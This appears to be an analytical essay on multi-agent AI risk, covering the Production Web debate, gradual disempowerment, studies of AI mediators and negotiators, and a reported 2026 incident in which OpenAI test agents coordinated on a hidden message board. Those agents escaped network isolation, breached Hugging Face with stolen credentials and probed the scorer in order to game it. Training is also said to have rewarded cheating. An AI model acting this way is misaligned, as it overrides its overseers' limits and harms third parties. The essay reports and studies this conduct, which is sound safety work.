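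Christiano still thought this AI was misaligned. He said that keeping someone content with each decision while drifting further from what they really want "is a paradigm example of being misaligned", and that he would expect this if people made no progress on alignment.

One commenter suggested that the disagreement depended on how hard the meetings were. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it has drifted only slightly, and the main problem is the pressure on the board. If correcting it takes a large fraction of the effort used to train it, it was already badly misaligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected the checks to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive company.

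Christiano's reading fits the original story better. In that story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters tuned by training for productive business, and the shareholders die. In Critch's revised version, the AI gives an honest warning and the board overrules it, so people share the blame. But the board has only asked the AI to move faster. An AI that was still trying to help would use its new freedom on behalf of the board, which presumably wants to survive. The revised version ends in extinction only if the AI needs frequent checks to behave well, and alignment research tries to remove that need.

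### Does competition favour companies that ignore people?

Critch also feared that companies interested only in acquiring more would outcompete companies that served people. Christiano answered with his estimate of savings rates. Critch accepted that supporting people costs little in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could give a larger advantage early on.

He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A starts to put efficiency first, and its automated companies make A rich enough to threaten B. B responds by letting a similar group grow. Each step is too small to make the leaders of A and B meet and regulate. The two groups cooperate easily because they share simple goals, and they eventually overwhelm both cultures. At first their AI does what its owners want, but its owners no longer care much whether humanity survives.

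Christiano asked why the efficient group would grow faster than people who cared about human flourishing and invested just as hard. He also asked for an example of the cooperation. Suppose the American and Chinese widget industries were expected to get ahead by sharing what they knew. An American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold them, and selling would also be better for the United States. Competition would therefore reward companies that looked after their own interests rather than companies devoted to widgets in general.

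Critch replied that automated companies might negotiate so well that they could agree to charge each other less whenever both would benefit. But aligned companies could make the same deals, so he needs to explain why the companies that negotiate best would also care least about people. He suggested that competition selects for speed and simplicity, and that serving human values is slow and complicated. That may be true, but he gave no concrete example, and he left the discussion planning to sort out the confusions in another post.

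### Would governments step in?

Shulman thought governments would prevent the story from happening. He put annual output at over $20 trillion for the United States, over $14 trillion for China and over $130 trillion for the world. Powers of this size regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming catastrophe, the advisers would tell leaders that everyone was about to die, including the leaders themselves.

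Within a country, the advisers would help the government notice and stop any company whose AI tried to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. They could sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought they would treat the danger more like nuclear war than like climate change, because their survival would be at stake. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could prevent it.

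The small number of governments matters a great deal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if everyone loosens their control over AI, and each party contributes equally. With 1,000 companies, an honest adviser would tell each board that its own decision adds 0.02 percentage points to the risk. Many boards would accept that for higher profits. With only two governments, each would learn that its decision adds ten points. Honest advice could leave the companies racing but give the governments a strong reason to stop them. This makes Shulman's argument stronger than Christiano's picture of a chief executive warning its board.

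Critch asked Shulman how confident he was that American and Chinese cultures would not race to give up control of their technology. Critch thought there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race in this way this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most.

Shulman didn't give a number. He said that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it very hard to imagine competition between company boards leading to extinction unless alignment had failed badly for both companies and governments. He thought that competition is dangerous mainly because it leads people to give poorly aligned AI too much freedom, and that reasonably effective single-single alignment would remove most of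 the risk.

### The Flash War

Critch's post also describes a sudden war. Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to answer any attack with total annihilation. One system malfunctions and reports a false attack, and the resulting war kills everyone. The result is the same whether the machines retaliate automatically or people retaliate because they believe the report. In both cases, the underlying process is that each side deters major threats by making its own.

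A commenter adapted this story as a reply to Shulman. In the adapted version, everyone does what they think is best for their own side. Leaders hand military decisions to well-meaning AI systems, wrongly believing that the systems are excellent strategists. The systems commit their countries to retaliate at the slightest provocation, then tell the leaders and sincerely persuade them that this is the safest policy. When something triggers the commitments, the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or people decide that their AI is still their best hope.

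Shulman doubted that people would completely and irreversibly hand over so much power to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction to be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. Bargaining might still fail and lead to mutual destruction, but he thought the AI advisers should have warned people that this was likely.

The commenter replied that leaders might see AI outperform people in many fields and assume that it was also better at handling conflict, especially if competition left no time for testing. Leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders could judge how well their AI handled conflict, that might be because researchers had already built the necessary simulations and tests.

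This is a good reply, because Shulman doubted that technical research on many interacting AI systems was particularly helpful, but his confidence in the advisers may depend on roughly that kind of research. An intent-aligned AI can still have poor military judgement, so Shulman has to assume that AI will get better at forecasting wars at least as fast as people give it the power to start them.

### Leaving cooperation to the AI

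Kosoy suggested that people might not have to do this research themselves. Once they had solved single-single alignment, they could ask their AI to design another AI that was good at cooperating. Even uncooperative AI systems would have an incentive to modify themselves to cooperate if they saw a small chance that others would do the same. She thought the question needed much more research, but that cooperation might require only single-single alignment. Shulman agreed that sufficiently smart aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation.

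In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) had already argued against leaving such work to future AI. He called it "a terrible idea" to leave AI the open questions in social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

The objection is most persuasive for questions that no experiment can settle. For example, if two AI systems drafted a treaty, each government might think it was fair and miss a clause that would favour the other side in 30 years.

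In a comment on Critch's 2020 post, Christiano described a less ambitious route from one aligned AI to many. People already have companies and governments that let them act together, and these could use aligned AI much as a person could. AI systems representing individuals could also take part in markets and democracies, and AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements. Besides alignment, Christiano wanted people to improve existing institutions and to make AI better at tasks that would guide society in a good direction. He didn't think computer scientists were the best people for either job.

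Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems that outsiders could see were beneficial and fair, which intent alignment doesn't require. Without such systems, he expected people to fight over what each AI was doing and whom it favoured.

### Information, bargaining and timing

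The hope that aligned assistants would help people coordinate combines three claims: that assistants would inform people about dangers, make bargaining easier, and arrive in time.

The exchange provides good support for the claim about information. Even the chief executive in Critch's revised story warns its board. An AI that hid a coming catastrophe from its owner could hardly be trying to do what the owner wanted. The Flash War shows that an AI might give a wrong warning or none at all, but that would be a failure of competence.

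The claim about bargaining has much less support. Christiano agreed that an aligned system would not automatically succeed at bargaining. Shulman expected governments to reach an agreement because they were few, powerful and afraid of dying, which doesn't depend on AI being a good negotiator. Honest advisers could settle some disputes about facts. For example, two countries that both expect to win a war might call it off if their advisers convinced them that both would lose. But if the countries want the same territory, each adviser still works for one side, and an aligned adviser might bluff if its government wanted it to. Nobody in the exchange cited experiments on this, though researchers have since run some.

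The exchange gives a reason to doubt that aligned assistants would arrive in time to help. Shulman remarked in passing that the more important coordination problems seemed to come earlier, between humans, while they were developing AI. A government deciding whether to slow down an AI race can't consult the trustworthy superhuman adviser that the race might produce. It has to rely on weaker systems, which it may not yet know how to trust.

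Shulman made this remark to explain why he was sceptical of research on cooperation between AI systems. It supports his scepticism well, because algorithms for future machines would do little to help officials already in a race. But it also weakens the case for relying on aligned assistants, because people would have to get through the most important coordination problems without them. Critch went further in 2020, arguing that progress on alignment would bring powerful AI into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties.

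### Would companies pay for alignment anyway?

Critch had another argument for working on something else, which was that companies would solve single-single alignment for their own reasons. In 2020, Critch rated research areas by how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe and by how neglected they were. He called the scores entirely subjective. Five of them were:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
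|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Interpretability (understanding how an AI reaches its decisions) | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Advertisers already pay to learn what people prefer, and technology companies need products that work reliably. Critch therefore expected plenty of money for work on both preference learning and reliability. He said in 2021 that he would reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies wanted. He wanted to steer newcomers towards problems with many people and many AI systems, but he wasn't asking Christiano to change fields.

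The disagreement depends partly on how companies decide when to release a product. Critch thought they wait until it is reliable enough, so research on reliability leads to earlier releases but not safer products. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so they would choose more reliability if it became easier to achieve, and the AI in use would be safer. He pointed out that companies in the Production Web make this kind of trade-off when they accept less aligned software because it is more capable. Critch answered that companies would make AI reliable enough to give its owners an advantage, but that this might not be reliable enough for humanity to survive.

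Christiano also noticed a tension between this argument and the story. The companies in the Production Web have a strong incentive to make AI serve their shareholders, yet they fail completely. If commercial incentives are enough to solve alignment, it is hard to see why the shareholders lose everything, and if they are not enough, further research would still be useful. Critch admitted that making alignment cheaper would make companies less tempted to give it up.

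Companies will probably pay to fix failures that customers notice. They have less reason to pay to fix the kind Christiano feared most, in which an AI makes its results look good and nobody can tell that anything is wrong. So commercial incentives could lead to a lot of alignment research that leaves out the part he worked on.

Rohin Shah partly agreed with Critch about incentives. He put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future, and said it was that low mainly because people already had strong reasons to avoid one. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would deal with the other risks. In a comment on Critch's 2020 post, he pointed out that governments will often demand AI with some loosely defined property, such as fairness. Companies would need methods from alignment research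 to meet those demands.

Shah thought that the Production Web story required failures of both alignment and coordination, so fixing either one would make it implausible. He guessed that one more technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment. But he thought the researcher's own interest in the subject mattered more, and Critch agreed enthusiastically.

### Gradual disempowerment

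*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) revived the worry about many systems in a form that doesn't need companies to turn against their shareholders. David Krueger, Critch's co-author on ARCHES, co-wrote it. The paper argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society through small improvements in AI, without any coordinated attempt by AI to seize power, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this.

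People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' need for people matters at least as much. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Companies therefore have to attract workers and customers, and governments need workers who can pay taxes. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent them.

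People might notice this and try to stop it. But if voters asked the government to protect their jobs, companies growing richer through automation could spend that money on influencing politicians and public opinion. Governments might also gain unprecedented power over culture, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

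Christiano's question to Critch applies to part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that devotes almost all its activity to AI operations with no relevance to humans. If every AI served an owner, some owner would have to want such an economy. They suggest that AI labour may become too fast and complex to oversee, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. But Christiano's research is meant to prevent AIs that no longer serve anyone.

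Their argument about citizens is harder to answer. A government AI that does exactly what officials want doesn't help a woman who has lost her job and whose taxes the government no longer needs. Her own aligned assistant could explain how she was losing influence but couldn't give her much to bargain with. Shulman's handful of governments might agree to keep everyone alive and still leave most people with no say in anything else.

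### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the damage worse but none that limits it. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas he would expect political movements, counter-movements and serious conflict. People also respond to what they think a technology will do, so the greatest disruption might come before advanced AI arrives, from the expectation of it. He calls this a social singularity.

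If he is right, people might start to coordinate early, without waiting for aligned assistants. But resistance doesn't always lead to agreement. One of Jedlička's own examples is a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A country that expects its rival to build dangerous AI might likewise speed up its own work. Kulveit and colleagues also have an answer to the objection, since they think people will have less and less power to resist. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth path, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

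Others think AI could solve the bargaining problem directly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), American and Chinese AI systems design a third AI called Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. A LessWrong commenter used this example to argue that coordination should be fairly easy once people have solved alignment. In one variant of the scenario, the two countries' AI systems advise their governments to build Consensus-1, much as Shulman would have hoped.

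An enforcer like this would help countries that don't trust each other's promises. But it could not be corrigible to either government, and both would need to check that it was neutral. In the main version of the scenario, the Chinese AI is misaligned and makes the deal anyway, which suggests that AIs can strike such bargains because they are very capable, not because they are aligned.

The same commenter suspected that the most important problem was the "intelligence curse", the worry that powerful institutions will stop investing in people they no longer need. Even if Consensus-1 enforced a treaty between governments perfectly, it would not address this problem unless the governments had written protections for their citizens' influence into the terms.

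## Experiments with AI that mediates or negotiates for people

Since the Production Web dispute, researchers have tested AI that mediates between people, AI agents that trade for different owners, and groups of AI agents that share a resource.

### Mediators for people who disagree

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in the UK took part, usually in groups of five. A group might discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16:

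1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts statements that might speak for the whole group. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The participants rank the best drafts, and each privately criticises the winner.
4. The first model writes revised statements, and the participants rank those.

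In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system with a human mediator, a participant who could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people's opinions moved closer together. If four people support a proposal and one opposes it, the group's agreement score is 60, the 80% in support minus the 20% opposed. In the main experiments, the score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

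So hearing the other side was not enough to make people converge. But people also seemed to converge when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may have come from consulting everyone privately rather than from the AI.

The minority also benefited. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, which had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. In a later trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

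Endorsing a statement is much easier than agreeing to a deal. A follow-up paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), describes common ground as claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them. A statement might record only that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Some critics doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think people should deliberate to reach consensus.

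Unlike the assistants in the Production Web dispute, which each serve one person, the Habermas Machine serves a whole group. Its developers trained it to win the group's approval and chose a voting rule that counts everyone equally. A shared mediator like this might help rivals coordinate, but they would first have to accept it and its voting rule.

People discussing the voting age also have little to lose by giving way. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tried a more bitter case. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the seller sent the wrong one. The seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a negative review of the other. In the experiment, 164 people played the seller, and the language model GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some of the disputes had a mediator running on GPT-5, some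 had an untrained person, and some had no mediator:

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI mediator, compared with no mediator, runs from 25 percentage points fewer failures to 11 points more. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but it gives no good evidence of one.

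The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. For example, it proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and that both sides update their reviews. The sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened, but another language model scored the emotions, and it matched people's judgements only moderately for anger and not at all for fear.

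When the two sides cared about different things, the AI also seemed to raise their combined score more than the human mediators did, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Disputes that ended without a deal counted as zero, so the gain might have come from better deals, more deals, or both.

In a smaller study, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 20 people used AI to prepare for a negotiation and 18 saw a human mediator. Both groups came to trust the mediator more and felt more confident in the outcome, but neither became significantly more willing to take the other side's perspective.

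### Agents that trade for different owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), each party had its own AI agent. The company, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting them. The goods were real and included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

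Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where their agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Agents can therefore reach agreements on behalf of different owners, at least over household goods. But no comparison group of employees traded for themselves, so we can't tell whether the agents made more deals than people would have.

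In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are 12% to 13% of the average price. Opus once sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The higher price created no value overall, because the seller's extra $27 came from the buyer.

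The people who lost out did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

This raises a difficulty for the strategy-stealing assumption, which requires aligned AI to be about as capable as its competitors. Haiku and Opus were presumably equally aligned with their owners. An owner may eventually catch an AI that cheats her, but she could find it harder to notice when an aligned AI gets her a worse deal because the other side's AI is more capable.

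In this market, having a better model made more difference than telling an agent to bargain hard, which had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher. Anthropic doubted that the agents were bad at following instructions, because one employee's agent had closely followed his request to talk like a cowboy down on his luck.

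The traders were volunteers from one office, and at least one asked his agent to be nice to his colleagues. Competing firms may give their agents very different instructions. The company also made both of the models it compared.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, more capable models realised more of the total possible gains from trade and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave an owner worse off than no deal. If everyone had a capable agent, everyone might benefit.

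But an equally good agent may help one side more than the other. In the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the seller's model affected the results more than the buyer's. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) covers 1,049 games in which one agent asked for something that another held, such as a refund. The outcome depended more on the agent that held the resource than on the one that asked for it.

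If this holds in real markets, a customer may not be able to make up for a shop's better AI by buying a better assistant. But the advantages for buyers and sellers in Project Deal were nearly equal, so the result may depend on the market.

### Agents that share a resource

Negotiating a price involves two parties, but the Production Web story is about many parties each doing what suits them. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and the fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit. The agents can take ten tonnes each, or 50 in total, every month indefinitely. If each takes 15 instead, only 25 tonnes remain, and the lake has 50 the next month.

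GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), gives groups of language-model agents problems of this kind, set in a fishery, a shared pasture or among polluting factories. The agents can negotiate over what each should take. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and the others fell short mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term consequences of what they took.

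Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that models that reason more do worse, which suggests that short-sightedness isn't the whole problem. They used a public goods game with four players, in which the organiser doubles every contribution and divides it equally. If a player puts in one point, all four players, including her, get half a point each. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better in any single round by keeping her points.

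GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed in 96 of 100 single games. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length first, contributed in 20. When Li and Shirado then had groups play ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions, but groups earned less as they included more copies of o1. An owner who compared her earnings with those of the rest of her group would think o1 was the better model, even though it made the whole group poorer.

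Both models are now old, and the effect varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 of 100 single games without extended reasoning and in 93 with it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in groups of ten, in a task where they lost nothing by helping others. It found no relation between a model's general ability and how well it did on the task, although a sample of eight models could reveal only a strong relation. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%.

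### When every agent obeys its owner

The closest test of obedience is Willis, Zhao and colleagues' *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They had in mind cases such as an online service that thousands of people's assistants use at once. If too many assistants send requests as fast as they can, the service slows down for everyone.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for a public goods game, a game about preventing a disaster, and a game about harvesting a resource that regrows. They asked for a selfish strategy in half of the instructions and for one that served the group in the other half. Each model then turned its strategies into programs, which played against one another for 20 rounds.

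The models broadly followed their instructions. The selfish programs cooperated 8% to 28% of the time and the public-spirited ones 33% to 91%, depending on the model and the game.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and the attitude of those who earned more. This table shows how much of the possible benefit the users ended up with, where 0% is the worst total the game allows and 100% is the best:

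| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish assistants. Each assistant followed its instructions, and the users did badly because of what they had all asked for. This is close to what Critch expected from competition between companies with obedient AI.

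Following selfish instructions more faithfully was not always worse for the group, though. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated much more than the other models' did until the last round. Groups made up only of these programs did fairly well, while groups of GPT's selfish programs got almost the worst result possible. Gemini may have followed its instructions less strictly, or it may have understood better that a selfish player can gain by keeping cooperation going. Either way, when all the owners had asked for selfish programs, Gemini served them better than GPT did.

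The better results in small groups fit Shulman's view that a handful of governments could restrain themselves when a thousand companies could not. In this public goods game, a player gets back half of what she contributes in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Another likely reason, according to Willis and colleagues, is that a small group will sometimes consist entirely of cooperative assistants, and other users then copy its success.

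The programs in these games could not talk to one another, make promises, find out who had cheated or warn their owners where things were heading. The results are good evidence that obedience alone does not prevent a race to the bottom, but they provide little evidence about whether advisers who could talk would prevent one.

### A shared danger

In Shulman's argument, governments hold back because they would die too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues studied a small version of this situation in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to pay a combined 120 units into a shared fund. If they fall short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with probability p.

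If every player pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the risk of losing everything. The two amounts are equal at p = 0.5, so paying leaves the group better off on average only if the risk is above 50%.

The researchers tested five models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20, running ten games in each condition. In groups of copies of the same model, four of the five models paid about the fair share whenever there was any risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the money could not help anyone. Human groups in the original version of this experiment raised enough money in half of their games when the risk was 90%, and in none when it was 10%.

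Groups of AI agents could be more reliable than groups of people at reaching the target, but mostly because the agents tended to pay about the same amount whatever the risk. Several models did this even when they could correctly identify which choice would pay better at a given risk. An assistant might therefore give its owner good advice about a danger but not follow it when making the decision itself.

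Huynh and colleagues also told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. With no risk, most of them then paid little or nothing, though Grok kept paying nearly everything it had. GPT-5.6 Luna paid an average of 7.7 units at a risk of 10% and 20.1 at a risk of 90%, which is much closer to what a sensible owner would want. At the higher risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also kept paying about 20. Qwen3-235B paid only about 10, and its groups never reached the target.

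Serving a self-interested owner therefore did little harm to most groups when the danger was great and everyone shared it. This is encouraging for Shulman's argument, but the researchers tested only one wording of the instruction and only groups of identical models.

Mixed groups, which the researchers tested without that instruction, failed more often. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target. When a copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and nobody else had contributed extra. One party can therefore cause an agreement to fail if the others do only the minimum it requires.

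Competition made this worse when there were few parties. Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six agents that tended to copy whoever earned more, and this copying favoured Qwen, the model that contributed the least. At a risk of 90%, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents met different partners, copying favoured Gemini instead. A small number of great powers might find it easier to negotiate, but if each cares mainly about staying ahead of the others, it may still be in each one's interest to contribute least.

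### Low stakes and willing parties

In these experiments, the mediators served both sides, and the trading agents closed deals without consulting anyone. The results therefore don't show how often a leader would heed an AI adviser's warning if doing so meant giving up an advantage.

The stakes were also low. A seller in the jersey dispute could lose a $3 bonus, and most of the agents were playing for points. A threat to the survival of a company or country might make people more willing to compromise, as Shulman thought, but it might just as well make them less willing to risk trusting the other side.

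Everyone in the mediation studies had accepted the mediator before starting. Hale and Gratch gave it each side's private priorities, which would help it find trades. An AI company would want to know who had built the mediator, and whether competitors could read what it disclosed, before saying how long it would delay a new model and for what price. A government would want to know the same before revealing which weapons it would give up.

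Tessler and colleagues allowed about 15 minutes for each question, and nobody fell behind while the group was talking. In an AI race, by contrast, each side has to decide whether to keep building during the talks. If both do, the systems they are negotiating about may have changed by the time they agree.

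## OpenAI's agents and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The case for studying one overseer with one AI depends on the assumption that a method that makes one AI trustworthy should also work for a thousand copies of that AI serving the same owner. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers some evidence about this, because it involved about 1,200 agents, nearly all copies of a single model.

### What happened

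From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. The company switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the most the agents could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

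Two accounts of what followed appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a note asking other agents for help, and the note grew into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the company's production systems and copied private data. Hugging Face announced the break-in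 on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible.

Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and OpenAI's August report gives much the same motive. METR instead concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents on the board had worked out within hours how to produce a passing answer to any task, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts (the records of what each agent did) and fail any agent that had found the answer in the wrong way.

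The two motives overlapped. METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, though METR had no time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI had not in fact set up a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

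### The case that each agent was misaligned

The simplest explanation is that each agent had learned to get a passing score by any means that worked, including the board. A reader suggested this in a comment on a post about the incident that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator. On this view, better intent alignment would have prevented the attack.

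The history supports this explanation. On 8 May, four days before the first message OpenAI found on any board, a lone agent tried to break through to the internet to get files it needed for a spreadsheet. No other agent had encouraged it, and the attempt failed.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. The site offered no way to set one, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both received a reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model.

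Whether an agent used the board also depended heavily on its task. In OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

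The agents often knew that they were doing something OpenAI didn't want. One recognised another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. If all the agents had reasoned like the one that stayed out, they would not have attacked, however many messages they exchanged.

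Agents have misbehaved outside this board too. METR had already recorded 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies going against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or making up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### The case that contact changed them

The other explanation is that communication between agents produced behaviour that testing a single agent would not have revealed. OpenAI partly accepts this, and blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that caused other agents to deviate from their goals.

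The attack spread quickly once the agents could share a way in. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. METR followed 533 agents that were active on the board at the time, and over 90% of them soon joined. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

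This figure probably exaggerates the effect of contact, because it covers only agents that had found the board. They were at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched, and many had found it while looking for a way to cheat. Among the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, only 21 cited helping their peers as a reason for joining, and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. Far more were interested in the scorer, although by then hundreds of agents were working together to fool it.

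Self-sacrifice is harder to explain by looking at one agent at a time. Some experiments could help the group but were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so other agents recruited volunteers. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay. Another told it that it had already lost its own chance of scoring and that the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent's gut feeling, according to its reasoning, was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise.

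An agent that cared only about its own score might do this if it had nothing left to lose, and many volunteers believed they were in that position. But agents also gave away discoveries and built tools that could not help with their own tasks. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that Eric Wallace, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told a security conference in August that agents with different tasks still thought helping the group could save everyone time.

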